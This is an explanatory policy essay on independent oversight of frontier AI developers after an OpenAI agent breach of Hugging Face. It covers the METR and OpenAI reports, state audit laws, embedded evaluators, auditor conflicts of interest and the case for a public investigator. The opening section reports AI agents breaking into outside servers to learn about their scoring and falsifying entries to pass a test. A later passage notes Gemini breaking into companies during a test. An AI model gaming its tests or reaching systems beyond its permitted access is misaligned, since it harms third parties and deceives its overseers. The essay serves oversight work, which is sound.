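METR's outside account changed the explanation of the agents' motive. In late July, Fortune described the agents as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. If that had been the main motive, moving the answers elsewhere would have removed much of the reason for the attack. If METR is right, moving them would have made little difference because the agents were seeking information about the scoring. OpenAI would instead have to change the scoring, remove the impossible tasks or train the model differently.

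METR also found clear signs of falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. The falsifications it found were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning about such tampering focused on the scoring program, not on people.

In other respects, OpenAI's account is more complete. OpenAI dates the behaviour that led to the breach to more than two months earlier and calls it a failure of alignment as much as of security. METR's terms did not let it look back that far. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also concludes that the safeguards on its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That conclusion matters to customers, but METR's terms excluded it too. OpenAI (2026) says the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its understanding of what the agents had done on its own and other networks. But CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI,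 and its work was different from testing the safeguards.

The two August reports were not fully independent, because OpenAI's drew partly on METR's investigation. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication or checked its claims. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. Hugging Face's evidence was more independent, because the company owned the servers and could examine them without anyone's permission.

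### Audits in Illinois, auditors in California

Of the three states with laws on frontier developers, only Illinois requires independent audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) requires each large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

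The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, assesses the company's internal controls and explains the audit method. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows.

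This is a stronger right of access than METR had, because it doesn't depend on an invitation. But the audit mainly covers the developer's safety framework and related disclosures, and the developer writes the framework. An auditor could truthfully find full compliance with weak rules. Incident reports come under a separate section of the act, which the audit does not cover. (That section confirms the Illinois deadline as 72 hours, counted from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred.)

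The most useful part of the audited section for checking containment claims may be its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is like California's and has the same good-faith exemption. An auditor who found that a company's logs contradicted its statement about catastrophic risk would have grounds to report a deviation.

California has begun by regulating auditors, through two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September. The first, whose final text GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. They can charge the company they assess a market rate, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. They must send the state annual reports on their methods and funding, but the law doesn't require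 those reports to include what they found at any company.

No company has to hire one of these organisations. A careful developer might still want an audit, because one that followed the law's standards is relevant evidence if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, though it does not decide the case. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, quotes the law's author as arguing that California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to act.

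The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody can sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove an offender from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on taking such a job during the audit, so an auditor could be lenient with a company in the hope of joining it afterwards.

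In December 2026, the first audit under the Illinois law was more than a year away, and California had until 2028 to decide what makes a verifier qualified.

### Embedded evaluators

Companies have moved faster with voluntary arrangements. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

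Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face behaviour because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted to be an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the argument. But OpenAI's own account supports it, since the behaviour appeared in May and the company never meant to release the main model.

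Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is also an evaluator, and Hugging Face is one of several organisations in early discussions. Separately, METR is investigating Anthropic's own incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

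OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out several of the terms:

- Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use, and will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful actions. It can set its own priorities within that run.
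- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs, which is less than an employee's access. Mowshowitz accepts that this first phase may lead to something better. The agreements may satisfy the White House accord, which called only for an external auditor or evaluator.

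Apollo's publication terms were drafted more carefully than those for METR's August report. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

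Four months from mid-November ends in March 2027, so it was too early in December to judge the results. There was already some evidence that rival companies would accept the same checker. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The published terms don't require OpenAI to stop a training run if an evaluator objects.

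### Who pays, and who is qualified

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits and could not have analysed the data in six days without them. It can afford to refuse fees because it has other backers. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which few organisations could match.

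Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that depend on it financially. Accenture may be big enough to meet that test, but it still has an interest in keeping the partnership.

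Financial auditing suggests that an auditor's other business with a client can be a bigger problem than the audit fee. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts, and about $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit, but still let those companies pay for the audit. The new AI laws are less specific. Illinois disqualifies an auditor if either party has a "financial interest" in the other, but doesn't define the term, so it's unclear whether a joint business group would count. California's AB 1405 is more useful because it covers any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence. A state could go further by collecting a fee from every large developer and choosing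 the auditors itself.

Companies also worry about their secrets, with some reason. METR has disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Requiring auditors to read sensitive material on the company's premises, as Illinois allows, is a reasonable precaution. Sending the state only a redacted report is harder to justify, since officials already handle confidential incident reports under the same law.

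A shortage of qualified people may limit outside checks more than anything else. METR has investigated OpenAI's breach, is investigating Anthropic's incidents, and now has staff or agreements for work inside both companies. Having the same organization check both makes results easier to compare, but a flaw in METR's methods could affect nearly everything outsiders know about the two developers. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that CCIA, a technology trade group, objected to the Illinois bill because no credible system of independent auditors existed yet. That was largely true in 2026, but it is a better argument for giving auditors time to prepare than for having no audits, because few firms will train people for work that nobody is required to buy.

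Evaluators can also cause the kind of incident they are supposed to detect. AISI's July test reached real outside accounts, and Gemini broke into three companies during an outside firm's test. An evaluator that runs agents should therefore meet the same containment and reporting rules as a developer.

### The case for a public investigator

Every outside check of the Hugging Face breach depended on OpenAI's consent or on traces its agents had left elsewhere. A public investigator with the power to compel records could get them from the developer, the victim and any cloud company involved, choose its own questions and dates, and publish a finding the developer disliked. It could have asked why OpenAI let a test continue after the June alert. In the DseWiki case, it could have established when OpenAI found its agents on the wiki.

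The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents, is a good model. It can demand records and testimony but cannot fine anyone, and the law bars the use of its conclusions about an accident in lawsuits for damages. It partly makes up for the shortage of experts by letting manufacturers and airlines contribute staff to an investigation if they follow its rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation into a fatal crash in California because the company had released information about the crash without permission.

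Other authorities can already demand some records. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and the EU's AI Office can fine a company that gives it inaccurate answers. Because both are looking for breaches of the law, a company has a strong incentive to tell them as little as possible. An investigator that couldn't punish anyone might get fuller answers, and could explain a failure even if nobody had broken a law.

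Speed is a more serious objection. The NTSB often takes a year or more to finish an investigation, and by then a developer may have replaced the model several times. The board partly addresses this by publishing preliminary facts within about a month, which would also be a reasonable target for AI. Staffing is another difficulty, since the new body would compete with METR and the developers for the same few people. It could start small, borrow specialists who have no ties to the company involved, and investigate only the most serious control incidents that reach an outside party. GovAI's proposal for independent investigations is also limited to serious cases.

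The power to compel records is of little use if nobody kept them. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight over Oregon. The NTSB found that workers had removed the panel and reinstalled it without the bolts that held it in place, but Boeing had no record of the removal. An investigator of AI agents would have the same problem unless developers were required to keep logs before anyone suspected an incident.
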